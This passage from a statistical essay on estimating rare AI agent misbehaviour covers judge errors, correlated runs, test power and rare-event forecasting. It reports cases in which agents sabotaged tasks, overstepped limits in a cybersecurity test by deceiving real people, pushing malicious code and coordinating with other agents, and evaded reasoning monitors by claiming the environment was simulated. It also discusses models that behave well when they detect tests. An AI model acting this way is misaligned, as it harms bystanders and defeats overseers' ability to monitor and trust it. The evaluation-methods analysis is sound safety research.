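Suppose nine of the ten models never sabotage the job and the tenth does so in 13.9% of runs. The tenth model still has a 5% chance of completing its 20 runs without sabotage. The average rate across the ten models is 1.39%, which is within the pooled limit, but the tenth model's rate is ten times that average. If the tenth model's rate were 5%, the whole group would show no sabotage 36% of the time.

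Pooling gives a limit for each model only if the models have the same rate, and there is little reason to assume that here. Adding the other two models to the pool gives 12 covert cases in 240 runs, or 5%, which is far too low for Gemini 3.1 Pro and may be much too high for others. To set a limit of 1.5% for each of the ten models, a tester would need about 200 runs per model with no covert cases, or 2,000 in total.

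A tester who reports separate limits for ten models is more likely to get at least one wrong than a tester who reports a single limit. If all ten models had a true rate of 13.9%, there would be a 40% chance that at least one had 20 clean runs and appeared to be below that rate. The Bonferroni correction is a simple remedy that divides the 5% risk of error among the ten claims. The limit for each model then rises to 23%, and the chance that any of the ten limits is too low is at most 5%.

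### When the judge makes mistakes

These intervals treat the judge's labels as correct. Lynch and colleagues say that their error bars leave out measurement error in the judge. For rare behavior, this error can be larger than the rate.

A judge's sensitivity is the probability that it flags a run containing misbehavior. Its specificity is the probability that it doesn't flag a run without misbehavior. The rate of flagged runs is then

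observed rate = sensitivity · R + (1 − specificity) · (1 − R)

Take a true rate of 0.5%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. In 10,000 runs, the expected numbers are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehavior | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No misbehavior | about 100 | about 9,850 | 9,950 |
| Total | about 145 | about 9,855 | 10,000 |

The observed rate is about 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate, and roughly two in three flags are false. The Wilson interval for 145 flags in 10,000 runs is 1.2% to 1.7%, which excludes the true rate. More runs would narrow the interval around the same wrong value.

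If the tester knows how accurate the judge is, the formula also works in reverse:

R = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, this gives 0.5%. But if the specificity were 98.6% instead of 99%, the same observed rate would imply a true rate of only 0.05%. Few testers know their judge's specificity that precisely. By the rule of three, to show that a judge flags fewer than 0.1% of innocent runs, a tester needs about 3,000 transcripts without misbehavior, and the judge must flag none of them.

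Having people check the flags is usually easier. Reading the 145 flagged transcripts would rule out the 100 false ones and leave 45 real cases, for an estimated rate of 0.45%. UK AISI had people check flags in its sabotage tests.

Missed cases are harder to find. Only 5 of the 9,855 unflagged runs contain misbehavior, so a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 40% chance of including any of them. Testers can instead measure sensitivity on transcripts already known to contain misbehavior. This will overestimate sensitivity if those cases are more obvious than the ones that occur naturally.

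If the judge flags nothing, imperfect sensitivity raises the upper limit on the rate from 3/n to about 3/(n · sensitivity). With a judge that catches 70% of covert sabotage, the upper limit after 20 unflagged runs is about 20% instead of 14%. High rates are less affected. Correcting for a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would raise Gemini's rate of 11 in 20 from 55% to 59%, a small change compared with the width of the interval.

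As a judge in the labeling experiment of Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in 11.1% of 90 calls. That figure can't be used to correct the sabotage counts, because the researchers chose transcripts with a moral conflict and told the judge that its labels would affect training. Ten models received no flags, which suggests that false flags for covert sabotage were rare. If the judge had wrongly flagged even 2% of their runs, the chance of seeing no flags in 200 runs would have been only about 2%.

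A more precise rubric can reduce judge errors. When Lynch and colleagues specified that any refusal or delay counts as non-compliance, Claude Mythos Preview's mislabeling rate fell from 85.6% to 6.7%. However, 75.6% of its outputs then had no usable label, mostly because it refused to choose one. If a tester drops those transcripts, the judge has partly determined which ones remain, and their misbehavior rate may differ from the rate across all transcripts.

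A judge's sensitivity may also be lowest for the worst cases. Anthropic (2026) tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught past incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The monitors would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, in which Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated. The monitors concluded from this reasoning that nobody could come to harm. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% on ordinary cases could miss every run that contains such an argument.

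Some bad runs never reach the judge. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which the model might have had internet access and found three incidents. The search had missed another set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them for review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

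### When runs are not independent

Repeated runs of one scenario tend to have similar outcomes because they share whatever makes misbehavior likely or unlikely there. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar they are. It is the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between scenarios. If p(x) is the elicitation probability of scenario x and R is the average over scenarios, then

ρ = Var(p(x)) / (R(1 − R))

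It is 0 for the uniform agent described earlier and 1 for the concentrated agent, which either always or never misbehaves in a given scenario.

If a tester runs each scenario m times, every run is correlated with m − 1 others. This multiplies the variance of the estimated rate by the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the total number of runs by D gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. With 20 scenarios, 50 runs of each and a ρ of 0.2, D is 1 + 49 · 0.2 = 10.8, so the 1,000 runs are about as informative as 93 independent ones.

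The table shows how the value of 1,000 runs depends on the number of scenarios at the same ρ.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 5 | 1.8 | 556 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.8 | 357 |
| 20 | 50 | 10.8 | 93 |
| 5 | 200 | 40.8 | 25 |

If 50 of the 1,000 runs are bad, the ordinary Wilson interval is 3.8% to 6.5%. With 20 scenarios, using 93 as the sample size widens it to about 2.1% to 11.5%. More repeats of each scenario would hardly help, because as m grows, the equivalent number of runs approaches the number of scenarios divided by ρ. Here, 20 scenarios can never be equivalent to more than 100 independent runs.

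In practice, ρ can exceed 0.2. The results of Podivilov and colleagues for a coding agent imply a ρ of about 0.37, so its 160 runs provide about as much information as 65 independent ones. The effective number is probably even lower, because the 32 scenarios covered only 16 different tasks. These figures measure success at programming, and misbehavior could be more or less concentrated in particular scenarios.

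A test without failures can't be used to estimate ρ, because every scenario has the same result. Suppose an agent passes all 1,000 runs across 20 scenarios. Its average misbehavior rate on those 20 scenarios is below about 0.3%, and a tester who cares only about them can ignore the design effect. For other scenarios of the same kind, the upper limit depends on how much the rate is assumed to vary between scenarios. If the rate is the same in every scenario, the limit is still about 0.3%. If the agent either always or never misbehaves in a given scenario, the test contains only 20 independent observations, and the agent could misbehave in up to 13.9% of scenarios.

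### More scenarios or more repeats

If runs were the only expense, a tester who wants to know the average rate in use would run every scenario once and spend the rest of the budget on new scenarios. But someone has to write each scenario, build its environment and check that it works. Let c be the cost of a new scenario divided by the cost of one run. The number of repeats per scenario that gives the most precise estimate for a fixed budget is

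m = √(c · (1 − ρ) / ρ)

If a scenario costs as much as 50 runs and ρ is 0.2, the best number of runs per scenario is about 14. It falls to 7 if ρ is 0.5 and rises to about 50 if ρ is 0.02. Testers rarely know ρ in advance, so they could estimate it by running a small set of scenarios a few times each, then choose the number of runs.

More repeats are the better choice when the question concerns one scenario, for example whether a failure recurs or whether a change to the prompt has reduced it. Lynch and colleagues' 20 runs per model serve this purpose. They provide an estimate of how often Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotages that project, but any number of additional runs would provide little evidence about its behavior in other research work.

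New scenarios also have to differ in ways that could affect whether the agent misbehaves. A hundred copies of one scenario with different company names may share the same trigger and so be closer to repeats. In that case, the tester should count them as one scenario when calculating the design effect.

### The incident of July 2026

UK AISI's cybersecurity incident combines most of these problems. Agents took unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%). According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents had to find protected data in one of two simulated networks. UK AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The unauthorized actions included deceiving real people and trying to get harmful code accepted into a public software project. UK AISI found no resulting harm.

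Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one run, and the other five models tested did not misbehave in any.

| Model | Runs | Bad runs | Observed rate | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
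| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The 8% figure is an average weighted by how many times UK AISI ran each model, and no model had an observed rate near it. With the same observed rates, the average would have been 3.4% if every model had been run equally often, and 21% if only Mythos 5 had been run. The other five models could also misbehave. They averaged fewer than nine runs each, and a model that shows no misbehavior in nine runs could still have a rate of up to 28%.

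The 21% for Mythos 5 is an average over different conditions. UK AISI had misconfigured some of the prompts, so the task seemed impossible to solve within the rules. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the instructions in ten Mythos 5 runs prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution, and the model tried the forbidden route anyway in seven of them. These ten runs are not the ten in UK AISI's headline figure, and trying a forbidden route inside the simulation is a different behavior from acting against real people.

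UK AISI reports that agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so faulty prompts do not explain all of the misbehavior. If only those ten of the 43 Mythos 5 runs had faulty prompts, the other 33 could include between one and all nine of the bad runs. The misbehavior rate with correct prompts would then be between 3% and 27%, before accounting for sampling error.

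People can also disagree about what to count as misbehavior. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to describing the agents as "going rogue" when people had asked them to hack. UK AISI had never told the agents not to target real people online, because it had not thought this necessary. Even so, deceiving a stranger to pass a test is hard to defend as a reading of the task. A scoring rule that counted only such deception would probably give a lower rate than one that also counted creating accounts with outside services.

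The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Sol's only bad run might have gone differently if the other agent had never run.

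The design effect can't correct for this, because the order of the runs matters. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of overstepping on its own and a 30% chance once an earlier agent has left something useful behind. In a series of 43 runs, a tester would expect about 12 bad runs if the first occurs in run 5, but only about 5 if it occurs in run 30. The same agent could produce either count, and neither would give the 5% rate. To measure that rate, a tester has to isolate the runs so that nothing one agent leaves behind can reach the next.

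The cluster probably had causes other than copying. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that four Mythos 5 runs independently used the same technique to make attack tools reachable from the internet, which suggests that the model itself tends to do this. UK AISI ended all runs within about an hour of the alert, so any still in progress may have stopped before they misbehaved.

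The 43 Mythos 5 runs are a poor sample of cybersecurity tasks in general because they covered only two simulated networks. With a ρ of 0.2, they would be equivalent to about 8 independent runs, and no number of repeats on the same two networks could raise this above 10. UK AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behavior is in other contexts. The rate seems to depend strongly on the situation. In a simulated version of a different incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

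UK AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), used both repeats and new scenarios. To study the original incident, the researchers restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of its work just before a key step and simulated all tool results. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued in every sample they observed, even with all 16. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples (Wilson interval 4% to 30%). This interval applies only to this situation, in which the model had already prepared the attack.

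To find out how common the behavior is more broadly, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 varied scenarios and tested eight models on them. Each scenario gives the model a cybersecurity task and an opportunity to attack someone unconnected with the task. With a ρ of 0.2, even one run of each of 100 scenarios would give a more precise estimate than 50 runs of each of 20 scenarios. However, the environments are simulated, and models may notice. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the restart experiments because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

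## Statistical power and what a clean result proves

A tester who has run an agent 300 times without a failure may want to know whether the agent ever misbehaves, whether it misbehaves rarely enough, or whether it is safer than the previous version. If an agent misbehaves in about 1% of runs, 300 runs will probably include at least one failure. To show that a new version has halved that rate, the tester would need more than ten times as many runs.

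### Detecting, bounding and comparing

If an agent misbehaves with probability R in each independent run, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − R)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − R)

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Detecting a misbehavior rate of 1% with 95% power takes at least 299 runs.

If all 299 runs are clean, the tester can also say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, since the rule of three comes from the same equation. But an agent with a rate of 0.5%, which is below that limit, gets through 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. To give it a fair chance of passing, the tester has to allow some failures. With about 1,940 runs and a limit of 12 failures, an agent with a rate of 0.5% passes 82% of the time, while one with a rate of 1% passes 5% of the time.

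Comparing two models takes even more runs because both rates are uncertain. With n runs of each model and true rates p₁ and p₂, the difference between the observed rates has a standard deviation of

s = √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

In a one-sided test at the 5% level, the tester accepts an improvement only if the observed difference is at least 1.645s, which happens by chance 5% of the time when the models are equally good. For 80% power, the real difference has to be another 0.842s above that threshold, or about 2.49s in total. Squaring this and solving for n gives

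n = 6.183 · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 runs per model. The table shows how the three sample sizes grow as the rate falls.

| Rate | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Runs to show the rate is lower, if it is really half (up to 12 failures allowed) | Runs per model to detect a fall to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about 385 | about 711 |
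| 1% | 299 | about 1,940 | about 3,679 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 19,400 | about 37,100 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 194,000 | about 371,000 |

These numbers assume independent runs. Repeating the same scenarios raises them by the design effect.

### The power of existing tests

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also arrived at 3,679 prompts per model. A two-sided test, which also allows for the new model being worse, needs 4,670. Kaur then simulated how often some widely used test suites would detect the same fall from 1% to 0.5%. The last column of the table gives the power calculated from the formula above.

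| Suite | Prompts | Simulated power | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 16% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 20% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 24% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | 59% |

The comparison is only of the number of prompts. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so neither directly measures how often a model does harm.

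Low power also makes positive findings misleading. If two models have true failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a tester who runs 520 prompts on each can expect about eight failures in total. Eight failures would show a significant difference only if they split at least seven to one. A seven-to-one split is a difference of 1.15 percentage points, more than twice the real improvement of 0.5 points.

In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, 20 runs per model were too few to rank Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.7. If their true intervention rates were the observed 15% and 10%, a two-sided test would need about 683 runs of each model to distinguish them. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest difference a given test can reliably detect. With 20 runs per model, if one model's rate is 10%, the other's would have to be roughly 46% for the test to reliably detect the difference.

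Repeated sampling can lower the minimum detectable effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example by Miller in which more responses per question reduced it from 13.2% to 7.5%. Testing both models on the same scenarios also helps, because some of the variation between scenarios cancels out. If the two models' outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, the 3,679 runs needed per model fall to about 2,980. But a simple correction for correlation can overstate this reduction. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied one to the output of five standard sample-size tools, and three of the results were half the number needed.

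### The likelihood ratio of a clean result

Even a test too small to establish a bound provides some evidence. The likelihood ratio measures how much. It is the probability of the result if the model is risky, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. For a clean result in n trials, with a risky rate of p₁ and an acceptable rate of p₀, it is

Λ = ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))ⁿ

Multiplying the odds that the model is risky by Λ gives the new odds. A Λ of 1 is no evidence either way, and a Λ near zero is strong evidence that the model is acceptable.

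Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, in which a risky model fails at a rate of 0.1% and an acceptable one at 0.05%. The risky model produces no failures 59% of the time and the acceptable one 77% of the time, so a clean result is about 0.77 times as likely from the risky model as from the acceptable one. Someone who thought the two equally likely before the test should still put the chance that the model is risky at 44% after a clean result.

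With a risky rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.5%, the same clean result has a ratio of 0.073 and lowers the chance that the model is risky from 50% to 7%. This is stronger evidence than a single failure in 520 prompts, which also favors the acceptable rate, by almost seven to one, because a risky model would produce about five failures. If the acceptable rate stays at half the risky rate, a clean result and a single failure are equally informative when the risky rate is about 0.13%. Below that, a single failure is stronger evidence.

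The next table shows how many clean trials would reduce the odds of a risky model by a given factor, if the acceptable rate is half the risky rate.

| Risky rate | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The factor a developer needs depends on the prior odds and on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing a risky model is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the prior odds are even, the developer needs a factor of 100.

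Kaur draws two conclusions from this arithmetic. For common kinds of harm, existing benchmarks are large enough for a clean result to be strong evidence, so it is wrong to dismiss them as worthless. For rare kinds, no benchmark of feasible size helps. With a budget of N trials, the lowest risky rate at which a clean result can reduce the odds by a factor F is about

ln F / (N · (1 − p₀/p₁))

Kaur sets a budget of 100,000 trials. If the acceptable rate of misbehavior is half the risky rate, the risky rate must be above 0.0014%, or about 1 in 72,000, for a clean result to halve the odds that the agent misbehaves at that rate. For rarer misbehavior, Kaur recommends that developers rely on other evidence instead of enlarging their benchmarks.

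Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, which is part of a security company, but anyone can recompute these results from the formulas. The limit of 100,000 trials is an assumption, and a developer who paid for a million could test for rates ten times lower. For agents, the limit could well be lower, since a run with many tool calls costs far more than a single prompt.

When the acceptable failure rate is half the risky one, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is almost the same as the chance that an acceptable model produces one. For example, 458 clean trials reduce the odds that a model's rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of 10, but a model with a 0.5% rate completes 458 trials without a failure only 10% of the time. A developer who considers 0.5% acceptable should therefore use a test that allows some failures. Requiring a clean result is more practical when acceptable models are much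 safer than risky ones. If the acceptable rate is 0.01% and the risky rate is 1%, 300 clean runs reduce the odds that a model is risky by a factor of 20, and an acceptable model passes 97% of the time.

All of this applies only to the kind of inputs tested. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. On a text similarity scale, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other but only 0.057 against the user queries. The benchmarks may still represent deliberate attacks well, but a clean result on them doesn't establish a limit on harm in ordinary use unless a further argument connects the two.

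Many published results don't include enough detail for this arithmetic. Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 counted harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts after sampling five responses to each. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the rate per response could be from 0.24% to 1.2%. Kaur reviewed nine such developer documents and found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator.

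### Does targeted red teaming avoid the problem?

Red teaming means deliberately searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. A skilled red team can find inputs that trigger a failure in most attempts, even if that failure occurs only once in 10,000 ordinary runs, so a benchmark's sample sizes may seem irrelevant to red teaming.

Kaur argues that a red-teaming campaign's success rate against risky models doesn't by itself show how much evidence a clean result provides. Suppose a campaign finds misbehavior in 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. A campaign that finds nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, which reduces the odds that the model is risky by a factor of nine. If single prompts elicit misbehavior 0.1% of the time in risky models and 0.05% in acceptable ones, the same reduction takes about 4,400 clean prompts. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85%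 of acceptable models, even five clean campaigns reduce the odds by a factor of only 7.6. If it succeeds equally often against both, a clean result provides no evidence.

To estimate how often a campaign succeeds against risky models, a tester needs a positive control, a model known to have the behavior. Kaur says laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their red teams catch them. The success rate against acceptable models is harder to measure, because the tester must first know that a model is acceptable.

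The number of trials is also easy to overstate. An expert who sends 100 prompts and adapts each one to the previous answer has run one campaign, not 100 independent trials. A positive control may be easier to catch than the real target. If the target detects that half of the campaigns are tests and behaves well in those, a campaign with a 90% success rate against the control has only a 45% success rate against the target. If the success rate against acceptable models is 10%, a clean campaign reduces the odds that the target is unacceptable by a factor of 1.6 instead of nine.

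### What prior knowledge can add

Another objection is that developers know something about an agent before they test it. Engineers had a similar debate about aircraft software in the early 1990s, when some equipment had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the average wait would be 114 years. They also considered removing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the falling failure rate. For the six programs they examined, waiting for the last bug that needed removing would take between 45,000 and 680,000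 years.

Testing is feasible if a system acts rarely but a tester can run it quickly. In one example, a system that receives one input a month would take 16 days to test if each input took a tenth of a second. An agent that handles one high-stakes request a month has the same advantage, although each run may take minutes or hours.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what someone with no prior knowledge should conclude from a clean test. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

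t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If we apply the same calculation to runs instead of hours, an agent with 1,000 clean runs has a 50% chance of completing the next 1,000 cleanly and a 9% chance of completing the next 10,000 cleanly. An assessor needs strong evidence from other sources to be much more confident than this, and Littlewood and Strigini found the usual sources weak. If a development method has succeeded in all five of its previous projects, the estimated chance that it succeeds in the next is only 6/7. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the software, which may not match the real system. Combining such evidence with a clean test increases confidence, but not dramatically.

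In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts about the test environment and the program that decides whether an output is correct then matter more. For agents, these are doubts about the simulated scenario and the judge. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

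Later work on self-driving cars calculates how much prior knowledge is worth. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, used conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a belief that can be defended, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its design goal, and the method assumes the worst case compatible with it. If θ is the prior confidence that the failure rate is at or below a goal g, the confidence after n clean trials that the rate is at or below a higher limit p is at least

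θ(1 − g)ⁿ / (θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

A RAND Corporation study that used no prior knowledge found that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. Zhao and colleagues need only 69 million miles if they start with 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human, but 476 million if they start with 10% confidence.

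The same formula works for agents. Suppose the goal is a misbehavior rate of 0.01%, and the tester wants 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1%.

| Prior confidence in the goal | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 76 |
| 50% | 296 |
| 10% | 517 |
| No prior knowledge (standard method) | 299 |

Prior knowledge can therefore reduce the amount of testing by about three quarters, but only if the 90% confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that, for a car, this confidence could come from a simple safety system that engineers can verify separately, such as one that stops the car. A developer could make a similar argument about an agent that has no access to the tools it would need to do damage. It is much harder to see what could justify 90% confidence that a model almost never lies about its work. With this prior, no number of clean runs can support a claim that the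 rate is below the 0.01% goal.

Experience with an earlier version may not carry over either. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is no worse needs another 19 million clean miles, and one who is 80% sure needs 170 million. The records also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that logs that count failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them conservatively. A log of agent misbehavior that omits severity would have a similar gap.

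Self-driving cars eventually drove the necessary miles. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) links to a report of 271 million autonomous miles, which is close to RAND's figure, though RAND's assumes no deaths. Quartz (2026) reports that over the first 220 million miles, all on urban roads Waymo had mapped in advance, the cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers. But this evidence came from cars already in service, so Waymo did not have it when deciding whether to deploy them.

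### Stopping when the results look good

The calculations so far assume that the tester chooses the number of runs in advance. In practice, testers often check results as they arrive and decide whether to continue.

A tester who fixes the plan in advance can show that an agent's misbehavior rate is below 1% with 299 clean runs, 473 runs with at most one failure, or 628 runs with at most two. An agent with a rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing any one of these tests used alone. A tester who starts with the 299-run test, extends it to 473 runs after a failure and then to 628 after another gives that agent three opportunities to pass. This raises its chance of passing to 9.3%, and every further extension raises it more.

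A tester who compares two models and stops as soon as the difference is significant also gets more false alarms. If the models are equally good, checking at five evenly spaced points raises the false alarm rate of a two-sided test from 5% to about 14%. With unlimited runs and a check after each one, a false alarm is eventually certain, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

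Anytime-valid methods keep the error rate below 5% no matter when the tester stops. They work like a series of bets. To test whether an agent's rate is below 1%, the tester starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the rate is lower, say 0.1%. After each run, the tester multiplies the money by the probability of the outcome at a rate of 0.1%, divided by its probability at 1%:

- after a clean run, by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009
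- after a failure, by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1

If the true rate is 1%, the game is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.99 · (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 · 0.1 = 1. If the rate is higher, the tester loses money on average. By Ville's inequality, someone who starts with $1 in such a game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The tester can therefore check after every run, stop at $20, and conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

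This flexibility adds few runs if the agent behaves well. The tester reaches $20 after 332 clean runs instead of 299. Each failure reduces the money by 90%, and it takes about 254 clean runs to recover. The tester has to choose the 0.1% before seeing the results, and a poor choice makes the test slower but still valid. Zhou and colleagues also describe a version that adjusts each bet using the earlier results.

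The bets still require independent outcomes. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how well models read price charts, handles related questions by betting on each episode's combined score. A tester who repeats scenarios could likewise place one bet per scenario instead of one per run.

Zhou and colleagues apply the method to audits in which the tester also chooses the next case based on earlier results. They look for a failure mode, which they define as a group that makes up at least 5% of all inputs and on which the system performs below a set standard. In one experiment, they simulated a model that had become worse at chemistry questions. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could confirm it with 15 to 25 observations. So few observations can realistically be enough for a common, severe weakness, but not for misbehavior that occurs in one run out of 1,000.

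An auditor can report a failure mode as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but Zhou and colleagues prove that no anytime-valid test can usefully declare a pass before the auditor has used up a budget set in advance, because the remaining attempts might still find something. A pass shows only that this auditor's strategy didn't find a failure mode. In their experiments, audits with a fixed sampling plan often passed models that had a failure mode.

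## Estimating rates too low to observe directly

To show with 95% confidence that an agent misbehaves in fewer than one run in a million, a tester needs about three million runs with no misbehavior. Several methods try to estimate such rates from a few thousand samples. Some record more than whether each run failed, such as how likely it was to fail or how close it came to failing. Others provoke failures and then correct the estimate for having done so.

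A behavior can be rare because few prompts elicit it, as with the concentrated agent described earlier, or because each prompt elicits it in only a small fraction of samples, as with the uniform agent. In the first case, the tester has to find the bad prompts or predict how bad they will be. In the second, the tester already has a suitable prompt and needs an efficient way to measure its tiny elicitation probability.

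| Method | Where the behavior is rare | Source of information |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-value forecasting | Across prompts | The elicitation probability of each tested prompt |
| Extrapolation over many attempts | Across both | How much success rates vary between prompts |
| Importance sampling | Across samples or across prompts | Failures of an altered model, or on an altered mix of prompts |
| Multilevel splitting | Mostly across prompts | How close each run came to a failure |

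### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst prompt will be in a set much larger than the one they tested. They convert the elicitation probability p of each tested prompt into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme-value theory, which engineers also use to predict rare floods, describes how the largest values in a sample behave. In one common pattern, named after the statistician Emil Gumbel, the share S of prompts that score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

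ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores. In a set of n prompts, about one should score above the level where S is 1/n, which is

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Converting ψ back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) gives the forecast. For example, suppose a tester examines 1,000 prompts. The worst has an elicitation probability of 1%, the tenth worst has 0.1%, and the line passes through both points. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then divides −ln p by 1.5.

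| Number of prompts | −ln p | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 26% (forecast) |

Running each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably produce no failures. The tester can make the forecast because they know how likely each prompt was to cause a failure.

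In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each request, they computed the probability that a Claude model would answer with one fixed harmful text, using its token probabilities instead of sampling. They then used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests, and compared the forecast with the actual highest probability.

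The Gumbel method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but their average error was a factor of 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some must have been much further off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of 250 (2.4 orders of magnitude). Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

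A fixed text is a poor proxy for harmful answers, because a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 requests and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5. This method takes far more computation, and it works only if the worst tested prompts produce harmful answers often enough to appear in a few hundred samples.

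They also tested 100,000 system prompts with multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's weights elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no tested prompt had yet made the misaligned choice the more likely one. Choosing an option in a questionnaire is also very different from acting on it during a long task.

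### What the forecast can miss

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, analyzed when this forecast goes wrong. They proved that with ten fitted scores it is typically too high, which is the safer direction and agrees with Jones and colleagues' results. However, the forecast relies on the upper tail being close to a straight line and the test set reaching far enough into that tail.

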